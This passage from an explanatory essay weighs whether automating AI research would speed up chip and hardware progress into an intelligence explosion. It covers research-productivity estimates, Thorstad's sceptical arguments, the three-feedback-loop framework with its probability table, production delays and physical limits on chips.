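The margin is narrower with more recent data. Between TSMC's 5 nm and 2 nm processes, logic density grew by 12% a year. If research effort still grew by 6.7% a year, *r* was only 1.8, and *s*·*r*, at 60% of that, was barely above 1. At the 6% annual density growth that TSMC plans until 2028, *s*·*r* would be about 0.5. But AIs need computing power rather than transistors as such, so price-performance is the better measure here. The price-performance of Nvidia's AI chips has been rising by 41% a year, which would put *s*·*r* above 3, though some of those gains came from changes that Nvidia can't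 repeat.

The result also depends on whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. In Jones's model, making 60% of research spending infinitely productive would speed up progress by a factor of about six (1/0.4² = 6.25). That is a large speedup, but it would not keep growing, because the remaining 40% would limit progress.

The optimists answer that AI would go on to automate the remaining tasks. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research fields in which advances in each speed up research in the others, and add an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads fast enough. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within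 six years. Because the simulation automates so little work outside software, its result is more informative about software than about chips.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the condition more precise for software research. In the long run, the benefit of better AI depends on whichever is slower, the growth of effective computing or the rate at which the shrinking share of human-only tasks stops being an obstacle. By the same reasoning, automating factory experiments would be at least as important for chip research as faster processors.

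### Thorstad's case for scepticism

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses the 18-fold figure for the opposite purpose. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. He treats Moore's law as a prime example and argues that AI would face the same problem when improving itself. AI researchers might cope better with large amounts of knowledge, he argues, but they would still run out of easy ideas, and even a modest decline in productivity would become a large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

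Thorstad is right that replacing people with AIs wouldn't make the remaining problems easier, but Shulman's argument doesn't require them to get easier. The difficulty of the problems and the number of AIs that the same money can run both compound, and the data on chips favour Shulman because the number of AIs grows faster. With an *r* of 5, twenty doublings of performance make the next one 16 times as hard, while the number of AIs grows a million-fold.

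His other arguments are harder to answer. He notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent over that period, which he finds implausible. In areas from chess to weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance. Shulman can reply that twice as many chips can at least run twice as many copies of the same AI, even if no copy is smarter. But a million copies may duplicate much of each other's work, and the historical *r* describes a human workforce that grew by less than 7% a year.

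Thorstad also warns against assuming that a period of acceleration will continue indefinitely. A 1960 model based on the accelerating growth of the world's population predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026, but growth later slowed. Thorstad is arguing against the claim that AI will become many times more intelligent than people, and he accepts that progress may accelerate for a while. Even if he is right, automated research could still speed up the next few generations of chips.

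### Three loops with different delays

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. In the software loop, AI writes better AI software. In the chip-technology loop, AI improves chips by doing the thinking at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories. The table gives their estimates, which they call very rough, and they don't account for obstacles such as regulation.

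| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | A trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | A million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

They put the chance of acceleration at 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three. The loops with the longest delays are also the ones they consider most likely to accelerate. They give production the highest odds because twice as many robots can build twice as many factories, so output would more than double if the robots also improved slightly.

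A long delay can keep even a strong feedback loop slow. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to slightly more than one new neutron on average, so the reaction grew, but it took two minutes to double because its growth depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that atoms release late. If atoms had released every neutron immediately, the same multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second.

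Part of the delay for chips comes from those already in use. Shulman points out that better AI software can run immediately on every existing chip, while a better chip design improves only the chips made afterwards. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that it takes about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist. If the new chips are twice as good, total computing power triples in that year instead of doubling, which is 50% more than with the old design. A new manufacturing process takes even longer to have an effect, because factories have to adopt it first.

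They also expect AI to automate chip research later than software research. Much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to the next and isn't written down, the work is more varied, and checking an idea often takes a physical experiment. In one scenario they consider plausible, software improves about a thousandfold and stalls, and further progress then depends on chips and factories.

Recent forecasts mostly leave hardware out. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues mention that better chips power better chip design tools, but they concentrate on software because hardware usually depends on manufacturing and construction that take years. They cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for software research, and calculate that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation if there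 were no other bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists hardware among the extensions still to be done.

The software estimates are lower than most of those for chips. On these figures, feedback is stronger in chip research but faster in software. A software speedup could still help chip research indirectly, by giving chip companies more capable AI engineers without new hardware. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the related point that models that hold the stock of computing fixed are conservative in this respect, since computing is likely to grow as well.

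### Physical limits

Acceleration cannot continue indefinitely. The estimate that chip technology has room for a million-fold improvement assumes that engineers approach Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed for a computing operation that erases information. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect room for only about a hundredfold improvement within the current way of making chips. Thorstad stresses nearer obstacles: transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if too much energy passes through them, and new factories cost billions of dollars.

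A hundredfold improvement takes between six and seven doublings, or about 13 years at a steady two years per doubling. Suppose AI takes over all the thinking, with a computing share of 0.6 and an *r* of 5, and starts at the same pace as people. Each doubling then takes about three-quarters as long as the one before, and chips reach the hundredfold limit in about seven years. By then a doubling takes about four months, roughly the longest a factory needs to make one batch of advanced chips. Going further at that speed would require both a new kind of chip and a much faster way of making it.
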